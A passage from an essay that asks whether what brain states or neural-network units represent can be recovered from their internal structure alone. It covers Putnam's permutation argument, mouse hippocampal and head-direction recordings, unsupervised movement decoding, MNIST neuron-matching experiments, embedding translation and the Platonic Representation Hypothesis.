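This seems a good answer to Newman, but someone who could examine only the rat's internal states could establish only part of it. By tracing the rat's wiring, she could discover that later processing depends on which cells activate one another, not on their location or colour. But Shea also requires that the relation in the world matter to what the system does, and explains this in terms of outcomes that natural selection, learning or survival has reinforced. The rat's map is about places partly because the rat found food by using it, so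 a duplicate rat with no past would be in the same position as Swampman.

### Putnam's shuffle

Putnam raised a related problem about language. Suppose Fido barks and Felix purrs. We could reinterpret "Fido" to refer to Felix, and "Felix" to refer to Fido. We could also reinterpret "barks" to apply to anything we have swapped with a barker, and "purrs" to apply to anything we have swapped with a purrer. "Fido barks" would then be about Felix, but it would still be true, because we swapped Felix with Fido, who barks.

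Any shuffle of any number of things works the same way. If a shuffle takes each thing *x* to *s*(*x*), then a name for *x* becomes a name for *s*(*x*), and a word that applied to *x* now applies to *s*(*x*). Every sentence keeps its truth value. In Putnam's example, "cat" now refers to cherries and "mat" to trees, yet "a cat is on a mat" is still true in every possible circumstance where it was true before.

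Adding a sentence such as "'Fido' refers to the animal that caused people to start using the name" would not fix the reference of "Fido," because Putnam can reinterpret "caused" and "refers" along with everything else. He can do the same with any further sentences we add.

Lewis replied that some candidates are better than others, whatever sentences we accept. He held that, other things being equal, words refer to the more natural candidates. Barking is a fairly natural property, but being something we have swapped with a barker is not. Putnam could reinterpret the word "natural", but Lewis was proposing a condition that an interpretation must satisfy to be correct, not another sentence for our theory. Reinterpreting the word for that condition doesn't make a bad candidate satisfy it. Someone who thinks causes determine reference can answer Putnam in the same way. This distinction between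 a condition and a sentence answers the charge that Lewis merely added more theory, but it doesn't explain why naturalness should help determine reference.

For the ring, Lewis's condition would exclude 40,304 of the 40,320 interpretations, because those 40,304 match "is next to" with an artificial relation among the headings. The remaining 16 all use the ordinary relation, so naturalness gives no reason to prefer one of them. It also gives no reason to interpret Oscar's "water" as H₂O rather than XYZ, because the two seem to be equally natural kinds of liquid.

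### Two domains with the same structure

A thermostat often contains a strip of two metals that bends as the temperature changes. Suppose we distinguish ten degrees of curvature, ordered from least to most curved. The only symmetry of this order is the trivial one, which leaves every curvature in place. The ten curvatures therefore match ten temperatures in exactly one way, with the most curved state paired with the hottest, say, so there seems to be no ambiguity about which temperature each curvature represents.

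But ten air pressures, ten ages or ten salaries can also be ordered, and the strip's curvatures match each of these sets in exactly one way. Within each domain, the examiner knows which item goes with which curvature, but not which domain the strip is about.

For the ring, we can add this uncertainty to the rest. Eight three-hour periods of the day form a ring, just as eight compass headings do. If the two domains are equally likely, there are 32 interpretations, or 5 bits:

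H(domain and map) = H(domain) + H(map, given the domain) = 1 + 4

(Hues form a ring as well, which is one source of the old puzzle about whether two people could see each other's colours inverted.)

Complicated structures are less likely than simple ones to have twins by chance, so a structuralist may reply that only simple structures have them. If a coin toss decides whether each of the 190 pairs in a 20-element structure is related, a second structure made the same way would match the first with a probability of at most 20! ÷ 2¹⁹⁰, which is less than one in 10³⁸. But structures in the world aren't random, and orders, rings and family trees turn up in many unrelated subjects. Twin Earth is also a twin domain by design, since XYZ is related to rain, lakes and thirst there exactly as H₂O is here. Making Oscar's thoughts about water more detailed wouldn't help to distinguish the two, as long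 as every detail was also true of his twin's surroundings.

Many structuralists accept that something other than structure determines which domain is represented. According to *Defending the Structural Concept of Representation* (2006), a structure-preserving map makes something only a potential representation, and causal or intentional mechanisms determine its actual target.

Separating the two also explains how a representation can be wrong. Suppose a map of Britain swaps Norwich and Cardiff. If a map represented only what it matched, this one wouldn't represent Britain at all. But if the mapmaker's intentions make Britain its target, it is a map of Britain with two cities in the wrong places. The separation also helps with Nelson Goodman's objection that resemblance runs in both directions but representation doesn't. A portrait can represent the Duke of Wellington, but the Duke doesn't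 represent the portrait, however alike they are.

O'Brien holds that behaviour determines which domain is represented. The thermostat's strip represents air temperature rather than salaries because its bending controls how the thermostat acts on the air in the room. Once the domain is fixed, the order of the curvatures determines which temperature each one represents.

Someone who found the thermostat in a drawer could see at what curvature the strip closed an electrical contact. If she also knew how metals expand, she could reasonably guess that the strip was for measuring temperature. But she couldn't tell from the thermostat alone whether the wires had led to a boiler or a frost alarm.

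## What has been recovered from brain recordings without looking at the outside world?

Someone could find out what the thermostat in the drawer was for by warming it and watching the strip bend. Ordinary brain decoding is similar, because the experimenter records what is happening outside the brain along with the activity inside it. Penn Engineering's *Researchers Use WWII Code-breaking Techniques to Interpret Brain Data* describes an example in which a monkey reaches towards targets around a central point while electrodes record its neurons. A program learns which patterns of firing go with which movements, and can then reconstruct new movements from the firing alone.

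In the simplest kind of decoder, the estimated hand position is a weighted sum of the neurons' firing rates. If **r**ₜ is the list of firing rates at time *t* and **x**ₜ is the hand position, the program looks for the table of weights W that minimises

Σ |**x**ₜ − W**r**ₜ|²

over all the moments in the training data. After training, the decoder needs only firing rates. But its weights depend on the recorded hand positions, so the link between firing and movement came from outside the brain.

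### From "decodable" to "represented"

Neuroscientists often infer that a brain area represents faces because they can decode faces from its activity. J. Brendan Ritchie, David Kaplan and Colin Klein criticised this inference in 2019. A decoder shows that a researcher can extract information from the activity, but the rest of the brain may not use that information.

*Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes four conditions an internal state might meet. The state may carry information about something, the information may be useful for the animal's goals, it may be in a format that other parts of the brain could use, and those parts may actually use it. A state can meet some of these conditions without the others. Signals leaving the eye carry information about which object someone is looking at, but a simple decoder can't extract it until the brain has processed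 the signals further. A rat in a maze may have states from which a simple decoder could extract the texture of the walls, even if the texture doesn't help the rat find food.

If carrying information were enough for representation, a person's heart rate would represent their excitement, and green leaves would represent past sunlight. Mistakes would also be hard to explain, as they were with the horse and the cow at night. In an example from Baker and colleagues, someone puts on glasses that flip the image and reaches left for an object on the right. That person's brain states carry as much information about the scene as anyone else's, so a decoder trained on them could still locate the object.

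Behaviour can provide some evidence about whether the brain uses a pattern. *The transformation of sensory to perceptual braille letter representations* reports patterns of brain activity that distinguished one braille letter from another, but notes that some of them might be available only to the experimenter. The study therefore compared similarities among the brain patterns with 19 blind people's ratings of how similar pairs of letters felt. The reasoning was that people tend to act in similar ways towards things that seem similar. A match makes it more likely that a pattern affects what people do, though it is still a correlation.

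Frances Egan has a broader objection. Activity in the fusiform gyrus, an area involved in recognising faces, correlates with faces, but also with face-like shapes and with two dots above a curved line. In her view, scientists describe this activity as representing faces because that makes their work easier to understand. She thinks the mathematical function the brain computes, together with what its states correlate with, explains its success.

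Heemskerk (2025), in *Decoding Cognitive Neuroscience*, replies with a 2017 study of face recognition by Chang and Tsao. He accepts Egan's demand that scientists use content to tell states apart, and that something other than convenience determine it. He argues that content in this study meets both conditions, because what the system can distinguish and decode limits which contents we can attribute to its states. This is a reasonable defence of content as part of the explanation. But researchers find out what face cells can distinguish by showing an animal faces, so the defence doesn't make content recoverable from internal states alone.

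In *What Is a Theory of Neural Representation For?*, Richmond argues that we can understand such explanations without first defining representation. He thinks talk of representation lets scientists use the structure of one thing as a model of another. His example is the Antikythera mechanism, an ancient Greek device that calculated astronomical relationships. Researchers describe its pin-and-slot part in terms of the Moon's uneven motion. Someone could work out this connection from the gears, but only if they already knew that the Moon moves unevenly.

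### Mice on a track

Some researchers analyse brain activity before they look at any records of stimuli or behaviour. Rubin, Sheintuch and colleagues (2019), in *Revealing neural correlates of behavior without behavioral measurements*, did this with four mice that ran back and forth along a 96-centimetre track with water at both ends. Miniature microscopes on the mice's heads recorded 452 to 547 cells per mouse in the hippocampus, which contains place cells. The microscopes detected calcium signals, which show when neurons are active.

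The analysis had four steps:

1. Treat the activity at each moment as a point in a space with one dimension for each cell.
2. Reduce the number of dimensions while keeping similar patterns close together. The method they used is called Laplacian eigenmaps.
3. Look for clusters. There were five, which they labelled A to E, and the activity moved among them in a regular cycle. It visited C twice in each cycle, and C turned out to have two separate parts.
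4. Look for finer structure within the clusters. In each part of C, the points formed a line, and the activity moved along it in a consistent order.

Rubin and colleagues then compared these results with the mice's behaviour. A and E corresponded to drinking at the two ends of the track, B and D to turning round, and the two parts of C to running in the two directions. Progress along the line in C gave the mouse's position much more accurately than shuffled data did.

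The activity didn't show which end of the track was which, because reflecting the track, with its two drinking places and two turning places, would have left the pattern much the same. Rubin and colleagues used the mouse's actual position to choose between the two versions. They also got the labels "drinking" and "turning" from watching the mice.

The same team recorded from 521 to 603 cells per mouse in the anterior cingulate cortex, an area towards the front of the brain, in three mice. Activity there was similar at the two ends of the track, and a round trip produced two cycles of activity, compared with one in the hippocampus. Knowing which part of the brain a recording came from is therefore useful background knowledge, because someone who mistook a cingulate recording for a hippocampal one would count twice as many round trips as the mouse had made.

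While a mouse was running, its cingulate cells tracked how far it was through the current run, regardless of direction. Rubin and colleagues call this variable "trajectory phase" and say it was previously unknown. Timing shows which end of the internal line is the start of a run, because the activity at that end comes first. But to decide that the line represented trajectory phase, they had to use records of the mice's behaviour to compare it with other candidates. Trajectory phase explained 67 per cent of the variance in the activity, compared with 48 per cent for time and 40 per cent for speed and acceleration together. They could compare only the candidates they had thought of.

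### The ring, awake and asleep

Rubin and colleagues analysed published recordings from mice looking for food. The recordings were of head-direction cells, each of which fires when an animal faces a particular way. They came from part of the thalamus and from the postsubiculum, two areas already known to contain such cells. The researchers again treated the activity at each moment as a point, and the points formed a ring, like the ring of headings in the previous section.

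A picture can suggest a ring where there isn't one. Persistent homology is a way to test for one. In this method, a ball surrounds each point, and all the balls grow at the same rate. If eight points are evenly spaced around a circle of radius 1, neighbouring balls touch when their radius reaches about 0.38, enclosing a hole that fills in when the radius reaches 1. Scattered points produce holes too, but these tend to fill in soon after they appear, so a hole that lasts over a wide range of radii is more likely to be a real feature of the data.

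According to *Quantifying the distribution of feature values over data*, Chaudhuri and colleagues also found a ring in thalamus recordings from six mice. They displayed it in three dimensions using a program called Isomap, which leaves open whether the ring was also present in the original, higher-dimensional activity. Persistent homology can help settle this because it works in any number of dimensions.

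A researcher can get a heading from the ring by fitting a closed curve through the points, marking it off evenly from 0 to 360 degrees, and finding the mark nearest to the activity at each moment. Even marks are accurate only if equal lengths of curve correspond to equal turns of the head. This isn't guaranteed, but the method works very well for the mouse recordings.

As with the ring of eight headings, the curve doesn't show which mark is north or whether the numbers run clockwise. Researchers determine both by comparing the curve with the measured head direction. They choose the starting point and direction only once for the whole recording, so these choices couldn't make an unrelated curve follow a mouse's head through hundreds of turns.

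The heading from the ring also explains the neurons' firing better than the measured head direction does. A mismatch between the two could mean that the measurements contain errors, that the mouse's brain is tracking a past or future heading, or that it is wrong about which way the mouse is facing. We can't tell which from the mismatch alone.

Rubin and colleagues found the same ring during REM sleep, when people do most of their vivid dreaming. They used sleep recordings alone to work out where on the ring each cell was most active, then used this to decode the heading of the awake mouse, except for the usual ambiguity of rotation and reflection. *Local origin of excitatory–inhibitory tuning equivalence in a cortical network*, a 2024 study of the postsubiculum, also recovers headings from a ring without using measured directions, and describes how the heading drifts during REM sleep, when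 the system is disconnected from the outside world. It is natural to say that the sleeping mouse's brain represents a direction the mouse isn't facing, but only because the same cells track the mouse's heading when it is awake.

The postsubiculum study started from cells already classed as head-direction cells, which researchers usually identify by measuring which way an animal is facing. *Modeling Neural Activity with Conditionally Linear Dynamical Systems* (2025) again found a ring in mouse thalamus recordings, but it used even more outside information, giving its model the measured head direction at every moment. We learn about the cells' dynamics from this result, but it doesn't test what someone could find without labels.

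### Holes in the floor

In 2008 Carina Curto and Vladimir Itskov showed how to recover the shape of an environment by looking at which place cells fire together. If two cells sometimes fire at the same moment, the patches of floor where they fire must overlap. A list of these overlaps can reveal a hole in the floor plan, even if nobody knows where any of the patches are.

Suppose there are six place cells in a corridor that runs around a pillar. Each cell fires together with the two next to it, and no three fire at once. Draw a dot for each cell, a line for each pair that fires together and a filled triangle for each trio. Then calculate

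dots − lines + triangles = 6 − 6 + 0 = 0

Now replace the pillar with open floor and a seventh cell, which fires with all six of the others. This adds six lines and six triangles:

7 − 12 + 6 = 1

For a flat, connected region, the result is 1 minus the number of holes, so the pillar lowers the value computed from the firing by 1.

This works only if each cell's patch is in one piece and the patches overlap in a simple way. If the first cell in a straight corridor also fired at the far end, the overlaps would form a loop, and the examiner would infer a pillar that wasn't there. She also has to know that the cells respond to places. Even if she gets the number of holes right, the calculation would give the same result if the room were stretched, rotated or reflected.

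Such a hole may reflect the room more than the brain. Rubin and colleagues note that the number of holes can depend on the areas an animal can't cross. But the head-direction ring appears even when a mouse is free to roam or asleep, so it must come from how the cells interact.

The activity of grid cells has a more complicated shape. Each cell fires when the animal is at any of many spots on the floor, which form a pattern of equilateral triangles. In a group of grid cells with the same spacing, the activity repeats whenever the animal moves by the distance and direction between two neighbouring spots. It is as if the floor were a single four-sided tile, and an animal that left one side reappeared on the opposite side. Joining both pairs of opposite sides produces a torus, the surface of a ring doughnut. Richard Gardner and colleagues reported in 2022 that they had found this torus in grid-cell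 activity.

A point on the torus doesn't determine a point in the room. If the spots are 50 centimetres apart, each tile has an area of 50² × √3 ÷ 2, or about 2,165 square centimetres. A room 1.5 metres square covers 22,500 square centimetres, so about ten places share each state of the group. Someone who followed the activity continuously could still work out the shape of the animal's path, if equal distances on the torus correspond to equal distances on the floor. They wouldn't know where in the room the path began, its orientation, its length in centimetres or whether the shape was mirrored. Knowing the animal's position at a few moments would settle all of these.

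Researchers who choose grid cells by looking for triangular firing patterns across the floor have already used the animal's position. The torus might also represent something other than a room. Rubin and colleagues mention experiments in which the same part of the brain showed grid-like patterns for non-spatial things, and predict that these patterns would also form a torus.

### Treating movement as a code

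So far, measurements of the animal have determined the rotation or reflection. A team led by Eva Dyer and Konrad Kording tried to determine it from general knowledge of how animals move. According to Scientific American's *Cracking the Brain's Enigma Code*, they borrowed the idea from code-breakers, who use the fact that some letters and words are more common than others. Penn Engineering reports that Kording compares ordinary decoding to breaking a code when you already have some messages in both coded and plain form. The new method is like breaking it with only coded messages and knowledge of the language.

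The program tries different ways of turning firing rates into movements and looks for one that produces each movement about as often as monkeys make it. The measure of mismatch is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D = Σ *p* log₂(*p* ÷ *q*)

Here *p* is how often the monkey makes a movement and *q* is how often the decoder produces it. D is zero only if all the frequencies match.

Suppose a monkey reaches in four directions, and we know that the neural states form a square in the right order. That leaves eight ways to match the states to the directions: four rotations and their mirror images. The table shows the results for three invented sets of frequencies.

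| How often the monkey reaches up, right, down and left | D if the decoder swaps left and right | D if the decoder turns everything by 180° | Matches with D = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40%, 30%, 20%, 10% | 0.32 | 0.52 | 1 |
| 40%, 25%, 10%, 25% | 0 | 0.60 | 2 |
| 25%, 25%, 25%, 25% | 0 | 0 | 8 |

In the first row, the frequencies alone are enough to identify the correct match. In the second, one bit of ambiguity remains, because the monkey reaches left as often as right. In the third, the method can't rule out any of the eight possibilities.

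The real experiments, which involved three macaques and several hundred neurons, had the same difficulty. *Life Sciences Reporting Summary* (Dyer 2017), a form that accompanied the paper, states that the team removed some target directions to give the data "meaningful structure". Evenly spaced targets, each used equally often, would have been like the third row. The team also chose among models by how well their results fitted the known distribution of movements.

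*A cryptography-based approach for movement decoding* (Miller, Perich and colleagues, 2017) reports that, with these choices, the method performed comparably to decoders trained with labels. The movements could come from a different monkey than the one whose brain the researchers were decoding, but that monkey had to be doing much the same task, and the researchers had to know that the neurons controlled the arm.

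Knowledge of the usual movements can also become out of date. For *Using adversarial networks to extend brain computer interface decoding accuracy over time* (2023), researchers trained a decoder on labelled recordings from monkeys on one day, then used unlabelled activity to adapt it to later days. This improved its accuracy, but in most cases it still did worse than a decoder retrained with new labels, especially after a long gap. They suggest that the monkeys may have changed how they did the task. A hand can reach the same place with the wrist at a different angle and different muscles active, and some of those muscle signals may be unlike any in the original training data.

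### Labels from another animal

Rubin and colleagues also inferred one mouse's position by matching the internal structure of its brain activity with that of a second mouse, whose behaviour they knew. If a state in the first mouse matched a state that occurred when the second was halfway along the track, they inferred that the first was halfway along too. This gave accurate positions on the track, and the same method gave accurate headings from head-direction cells.

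The mice had different neurons, so the researchers couldn't match them cell by cell. They relied instead on similar relations among the states, much as Laakso and Cottrell did when they compared networks with different numbers of units. The method also worked for the same mouse on different days, even though only 41 to 64 per cent of the active cells were the same.

An examiner using this method would need no information about where the first mouse was, but she would need labels for the second mouse and a reason to think the two mice were doing the same thing. According to Rubin and colleagues, meanings carry over from one mouse to another only up to the symmetry of the structure, so she could also match the two the wrong way round.

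*Sample-Efficient Decoding of Visual Stimuli from fMRI Through Inter-Individual Functional Alignment* (2025) aligned different people's fMRI responses so that a decoder could identify videos and pictures seen by someone it wasn't trained on. For each brain recording, the decoder ranked the possible images, and aligning the responses halved the median rank of the correct one compared with matching brains by anatomy. The decoder learned which responses went with which images from the other people's data.

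Rubin and colleagues expect such methods to become less reliable as tasks become more complicated. Two mice on a narrow track have little choice about what to do. If they could solve a harder task in different ways, the structures of their neural activity might no longer match, and knowing what one mouse's states represented wouldn't help identify what the other's represented.

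## What has been recovered from artificial networks without labels?

Researchers can read every weight in an artificial network exactly, which they cannot do in a mouse brain, and can train thousands of networks on the same task. Lässig used these advantages to test whether the relations among a network's output neurons reveal what each neuron represents.

His networks classified images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Each network had 784 input neurons (one for each pixel in a 28-by-28 image), two hidden layers of 50 neurons each, and ten output neurons, one for each digit. He left 1,000 networks untrained, gave 1,000 standard training, and trained 1,000 with dropout, which randomly switches off some hidden neurons (here 20 per cent) during training so that the network can't depend too heavily on any one of them. The two kinds of trained network classified digits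 almost equally well.

### Ten shuffled neurons

Each output neuron has 50 incoming weights. Lässig shuffled the output neurons, so that their order gave nothing away, and then compared the weights of every pair using cosine similarity:

cos(**a**, **b**) = (**a** · **b**) ÷ (|**a**| |**b**|)

This is 1 if two lists of weights point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. The ten neurons give a ten-by-ten table of similarities, and the matching procedure uses nothing else from the test network:

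1. Average the tables of five networks whose output neurons already have the right labels. This is the reference.
2. Take the table of a shuffled network and try all 3,628,800 ways of assigning the ten digits to its neurons.
3. Choose the assignment that makes the table differ least from the reference, measured by the sum of the squared differences.

In an invented example with three digits, the reference similarities are 0.6 for 4 and 9, 0.2 for 4 and 1, and 0.1 for 9 and 1. In the shuffled network, the similarities are 0.5 for neurons P and R, 0.3 for Q and R, and 0.1 for P and Q.

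| P | Q | R | Sum of squared differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1 | 4 | 0.02 |
| 4 | 1 | 9 | 0.06 |
| 1 | 9 | 4 | 0.18 |
| 1 | 4 | 9 | 0.26 |
| 4 | 9 | 1 | 0.38 |
| 9 | 4 | 1 | 0.42 |

The procedure would choose the first row, but the second comes close. If the similarity had been 0.25 between P and Q and 0.15 between Q and R, the procedure would have chosen the second.

Lässig's procedure labelled every neuron correctly in networks trained with dropout. It labelled 38 per cent correctly in networks with standard training and 12 per cent in untrained networks, compared with 10 per cent for guessing. He tried it on only ten networks of each kind, so the true success rate for dropout networks could be well below 100 per cent. A procedure that failed on one network in four would still succeed ten times in a row about 6 per cent of the time (0.75¹⁰). Luck can't explain the result, because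 guessing would label a whole network correctly only once in 3.6 million attempts.

The two kinds of training gave such different results because the correct assignment fitted the reference much better than any other in a dropout network, while many wrong assignments fitted almost as well in a network with standard training. Lässig suggests, but didn't test, that dropout makes the neurons for similar digits share features, which gives each digit a more distinctive place among the rest. His results show that two networks can do the same job equally well but differ greatly in how much can be inferred about that job from their internal relations.

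Lässig also trained a decoder network on the similarity tables of 800 networks with labelled neurons, then tested whether it could identify individual neurons in 200 others. It was right about 75 per cent of the time for networks trained with dropout, 25 per cent for those with standard training and 10 per cent for untrained ones. Its accuracy dropped substantially when it was given a neuron's similarities to the other nine but not the similarities among those nine. In the example of the four points, each point's own distances were enough to identify it, but those distances were exact. Similarities vary from one trained network to the next, so the decoder benefits from having the whole table.

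With only two output neurons, matching did no better than chance, because swapping the two leaves their similarity unchanged. As Lässig included more neurons, accuracy rose from 50 per cent with two, which is chance, to 100 per cent with ten, which is ten times chance. Part of the rise relative to chance is arithmetic, because a perfect score with *k* neurons is *k* times chance. But accuracy itself also doubled, although ten neurons can be assigned in far more ways.

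The reference didn't have to come from networks with the same hidden layers as the test networks. Lässig tried two layers of 50 neurons, two layers of 25, and a single layer of 100. References from each design worked well on test networks of all three.

### What the reference networks supplied

The examiner in this experiment never sees a test network respond to an image, but she does have five other networks with labelled neurons, or 800 if she uses the learned decoder. Without those labels, she could match a neuron in one network to a neuron in another, but she could not discover that either had anything to do with sevens. Rubin and colleagues depended on a second mouse in the same way.

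Lässig considers the objection that his procedures are external decoders, like the program that opens a string of bits as a JPEG. He replies that the procedures discover structure in the network, whereas the JPEG format is an arbitrary convention. His reply is right about the correspondence between networks, which the similarities do identify, but it doesn't account for the word "seven", which reached the reference networks through a record of the images people used to train them.

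Lässig thinks a decoder could also infer context, such as the dataset. In support, he reports that a classifier used output weights to tell whether a network had been trained on MNIST (images of digits) or Fashion-MNIST (images of clothing). The classifier was right for 99.8 per cent of dropout networks and 84.3 per cent of networks with standard training. But it had learned from networks labelled with one of these two datasets, so it would have assigned one of those labels even to a network trained on something else.

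The perfect score also leaves open whether the digits were the right way round. Nothing in the design of these networks shows which pixels are neighbours, because every input neuron connects to every neuron in the first hidden layer. If someone flips every training image left to right and moves each pixel's starting weights with it, training goes exactly as before and produces the same output weights. The rearranged starting weights were just as likely as the original ones, since both are random. So for every network that learned from ordinary digits, there is an equally probable one that learned from mirror-image digits and has identical output weights. The same reasoning applies to scrambled pixels, as long as every image is scrambled in the same way. Like the list of distances within a hand, Lässig's table of similarities can identify the parts without showing which way round the whole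 is.

Lässig recovers the kind of shape that a neuron responds to, but this doesn't show what the digits mean. On a Twin Earth, people might write "7" for four and "4" for seven, but otherwise have the same handwriting as us. A network that learned to sort their digits by shape could be a duplicate of one of Lässig's.

Lässig used weights rather than activations. The weights show which neuron would respond to a seven, but not whether the network is processing one now. He regards weights as a reasonable substitute for patterns of activity in such simple networks, but says researchers should also analyse activity, particularly in brains.

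### How far from the middle?

In a second experiment, Lässig shuffled the 784 input neurons and tried to infer the position of each one's pixel. There are far too many orderings of 784 neurons to search, so he used only the learned decoder. R², the share of the variation in position that the decoder explains, was 0.844 for standard training, 0.695 for dropout and about zero for untrained networks. For output neurons, dropout had done better than standard training, and he doesn't know why the order reversed.

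The "position" in this experiment is the distance from the centre of the image. For a pixel in row *i* and column *j*, counting from 0, it is

√((*i* − 13.5)² + (*j* − 13.5)²)

Distances from the centre have a standard deviation of about 4 pixels, so an R² of 0.844 corresponds to a typical error of about 1.6 pixels. That is quite accurate, but distance from the centre doesn't distinguish left from right or above from below. For example, a pixel 2.5 rows below the centre and 9.5 columns to its right is √96.5, or about 9.8, pixels away. Rotating or reflecting the image can move it to seven other positions at the same distance. Even a decoder with a perfect score would therefore leave 3 bits of uncertainty about which of the eight pixels was the correct one, so the experiment doesn't test whether a network's weights reveal left and right.

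The task may also be easier than it sounds. MNIST digits sit near the middle of their images, so the pixels around the edge are almost always black. Training affects the weights from those pixels differently from the rest, so a decoder could do fairly well by learning to recognize the weights of an unused pixel. However, Lässig found that the decoder performed much better when given all the similarities than when given only those of the pixel in question.

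### Translating between text embeddings

Lässig's labelled networks had all learned the same task from the same images. In two experiments from 2025, researchers tried to match networks that had much less in common.

The first used text embeddings. An embedding model turns a piece of text into a list of several hundred numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Two models usually give the same sentence completely different lists. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tried to translate one model's embeddings into another's without seeing any text embedded by both. They were concerned about security, and wanted to know whether someone who stole a database containing only embeddings from an unknown model could learn anything about the documents.

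Their method, vec2vec, starts with a million embeddings from each model, made from different pieces of text. It trains a translator to meet several requirements at once:

- The translated embeddings should look, as a collection, like genuine ones from the other model. A second network tries to tell them apart, and the translator learns to fool it.
- Translating an embedding into the other model's space and back again should return the original.
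- If two embeddings were similar before translation, they should be about equally similar afterwards.

The first requirement resembles the method of Dyer and Kording, who looked for a decoder that would produce each movement about as often as monkeys make it. This requirement isn't enough by itself, because a translator could produce a realistic collection of embeddings but pair them with the wrong texts. When Jha and colleagues removed either of the other two requirements, the translator almost never found the right text.

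A translation passed the test if it was closer to the correct embedding than to any of 8,191 others. For pairs of models built on different underlying language models, between 82 and 100 per cent of translations passed. Untranslated embeddings did no better than guessing. Neither did a set of standard matching methods, even though they were given both models' embeddings of the same texts and only had to pair them up.

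The method also failed in several ways:

| Translation | What was different | Correct embedding ranked first |
|---|---|---|
| GTR to E5 | Wikipedia answers and user queries, as in training | 84% |
| GTR to E5 | Medical records | 1% |
| GTE to GTR | Only 10,000 GTE embeddings for training | 1% |
| GTE to GTR | 50,000 GTE embeddings for training | 81% |
| Granite to CLIP | CLIP learned from images as well as text | 35% |
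| GTE to CLIP | CLIP learned from images as well as text | 0% |

Training was also unreliable. In 15 attempts from different random starting points, 14 reached 80 per cent accuracy when the two models were related, but only 3 of 15 did when they were unrelated. Jha and colleagues report the best of several attempts, but someone with a stolen database would have no correct answers to check against and would need another way to tell whether an attempt had worked.

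The translations carried some of the meaning of the documents. Jha and colleagues fed translated embeddings of 50 emails from Enron, a defunct energy company, into a program that generates text from embeddings. For the best pair of models, a language model judged that 80 per cent of the results revealed something about the original email. The test was generous because any information at all counted. For example, an email with the subject "Enron Bashing on Frontline" produced a sentence about an employee complaint at "NROn".

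The examiner recovered a lot from very little, but she knew that the hidden documents were English text, and she had a second model that could embed any sentence she chose. That model let her connect the numbers to words. If both databases had come from unknown models, vec2vec could still have aligned them, but she would not have known what either set of numbers represented.

### Matching pictures to words

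The second experiment tried to match images with words. Schnaus, Araslanov and Cremers (2025), in *It's a (Blind) Match! Towards Vision-Language Correspondence without Parallel Data*, relied on the idea that a vision model and a language model might both place cats closer to dogs than to aeroplanes. They averaged a vision model's embeddings of many pictures of each kind of object, and a language model's embeddings of several phrases naming it. Then they looked for the pairing π of pictures with words that minimised

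Σ (*d*(*i*, *j*) − *d*′(π(*i*), π(*j*)))²

where *d* is the distance between two kinds of picture and *d*′ the distance between the words paired with them. This is much the same search as Lässig's, except that the reference comes from a language model instead of other networks of the same type.

With ten kinds of object, a computer can find the best pairing with certainty. The most successful vision model was DINOv2, which learns from images without captions or labels. Its best results were 80 per cent of pairs correct on one collection of pictures and 100 per cent on another. Since the search was exact, a wrong pairing must have fit the distances in the first collection better than the correct one did.

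Schnaus and colleagues had used labels to decide which pictures to average together. To avoid using labels, they had a standard clustering program sort the pictures into ten groups, then matched the groups with the ten words. The best combination of models labelled 51.1 per cent of the pictures correctly, compared with 10 per cent for guessing. They describe this as the first fully unsupervised image classifier. The method still requires a list of ten words known to name the ten kinds of object in the pictures.

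Accuracy could be high for sets of up to about 40 classes, but it fell as the sets grew. Schnaus and colleagues had chosen these sets because their image distances and word distances agreed well, which they could check only because they knew the correct pairings. The result therefore shows that such sets exist, but not that someone without the correct pairings could find one. They also note that some concepts, such as freedom of speech, have no clear counterpart in pictures, and that symmetries can make two pairings fit equally well.

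Some of the agreement between images and words may not depend on anything the vision models learned. When Schnaus and colleagues shuffled correct pairings of pictures and captions, agreement fell steadily, as expected. Shuffling also reduced agreement when they used a vision network with random weights, or just the raw pixels, though agreement started lower. They suggest that related things tend to appear in similar-looking pictures, such as animals against green landscapes, and that a random network roughly preserves those similarities.

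### Do networks converge?

Both experiments built on the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. According to the hypothesis, as networks become larger and learn from more data, their representations converge on a shared model of the world, whether they learn from images or text. If that were true, labels from one network would help interpret almost any other.

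Their main evidence came from 1,024 images from Wikipedia and the accompanying text. For each item, they found its ten nearest neighbours according to a vision model and its ten nearest according to a language model, then counted how many were the same. The score is the average of

(number of neighbours in common) ÷ *k*

where *k* is the number of neighbours, here ten. Better language models had higher scores.

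Researchers have since found problems with this evidence. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that large networks can look more alike for reasons unrelated to what they represent. Many measures compare all the distances or similarities at once, and these give even unrelated networks a positive score that grows roughly in proportion to *d*/*n*, where *d* is the number of units in a layer and *n* is the number of inputs. Wider networks therefore score higher by chance. The nearest-neighbour score is much less affected because its chance level is *k*/(*n* − 1), or about 1 per cent in the Wikipedia test, however wide the networks are.

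The number of layers also affects the reported score, because researchers often compare every layer of one network with every layer of another and report the highest result. Two networks with 12 layers each give 144 comparisons, and two with 48 layers give 2,304, so the deeper pair has more chances of a high score by luck.

Gröger and colleagues corrected for both effects by pairing images with the wrong text and repeating the whole analysis many times, including the search for the best layers. They counted a score as meaningful only if it was higher than nearly all the scores from shuffled pairs. Most of the apparent convergence in overall structure then disappeared. Images and text still shared nearest neighbours to a significant degree, but the distances to those neighbours didn't match. They instead propose an "Aristotelian" hypothesis that networks converge on which things are near each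 other.

*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev et al., 2026) questions even that. In a collection of only 1,024 items, an item's nearest neighbours may not be very similar to it. A vision model and a language model might both pair one car with another because the collection contains only two cars. In a larger collection, the vision model might pair the car with one photographed from the same angle, while the language model might pair it with one of the same make.

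Koepke and colleagues tested whether vision and language models still agree on an item's nearest neighbours when the collection is larger. They kept the same items but looked for their neighbours in collections of up to 15 million. On average, the number of neighbours the two models shared, out of ten, fell from 1.35 to 0.08. This is still far above chance, but it is poor evidence that the models represent the world in the same way. When the nearest 1 per cent of the collection counted as neighbours, instead of the nearest ten items, agreement stayed about the same as the collection grew. Koepke and colleagues conclude that images and text share broad categories but not the finer arrangement within them. They think the "local" agreement that survived Gröger and colleagues' correction was also this coarse agreement, since ten neighbours out of 1,024 is about 1 per cent of the collection. They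 also found that the trend for better language models to agree more with vision models levels off among recent models.

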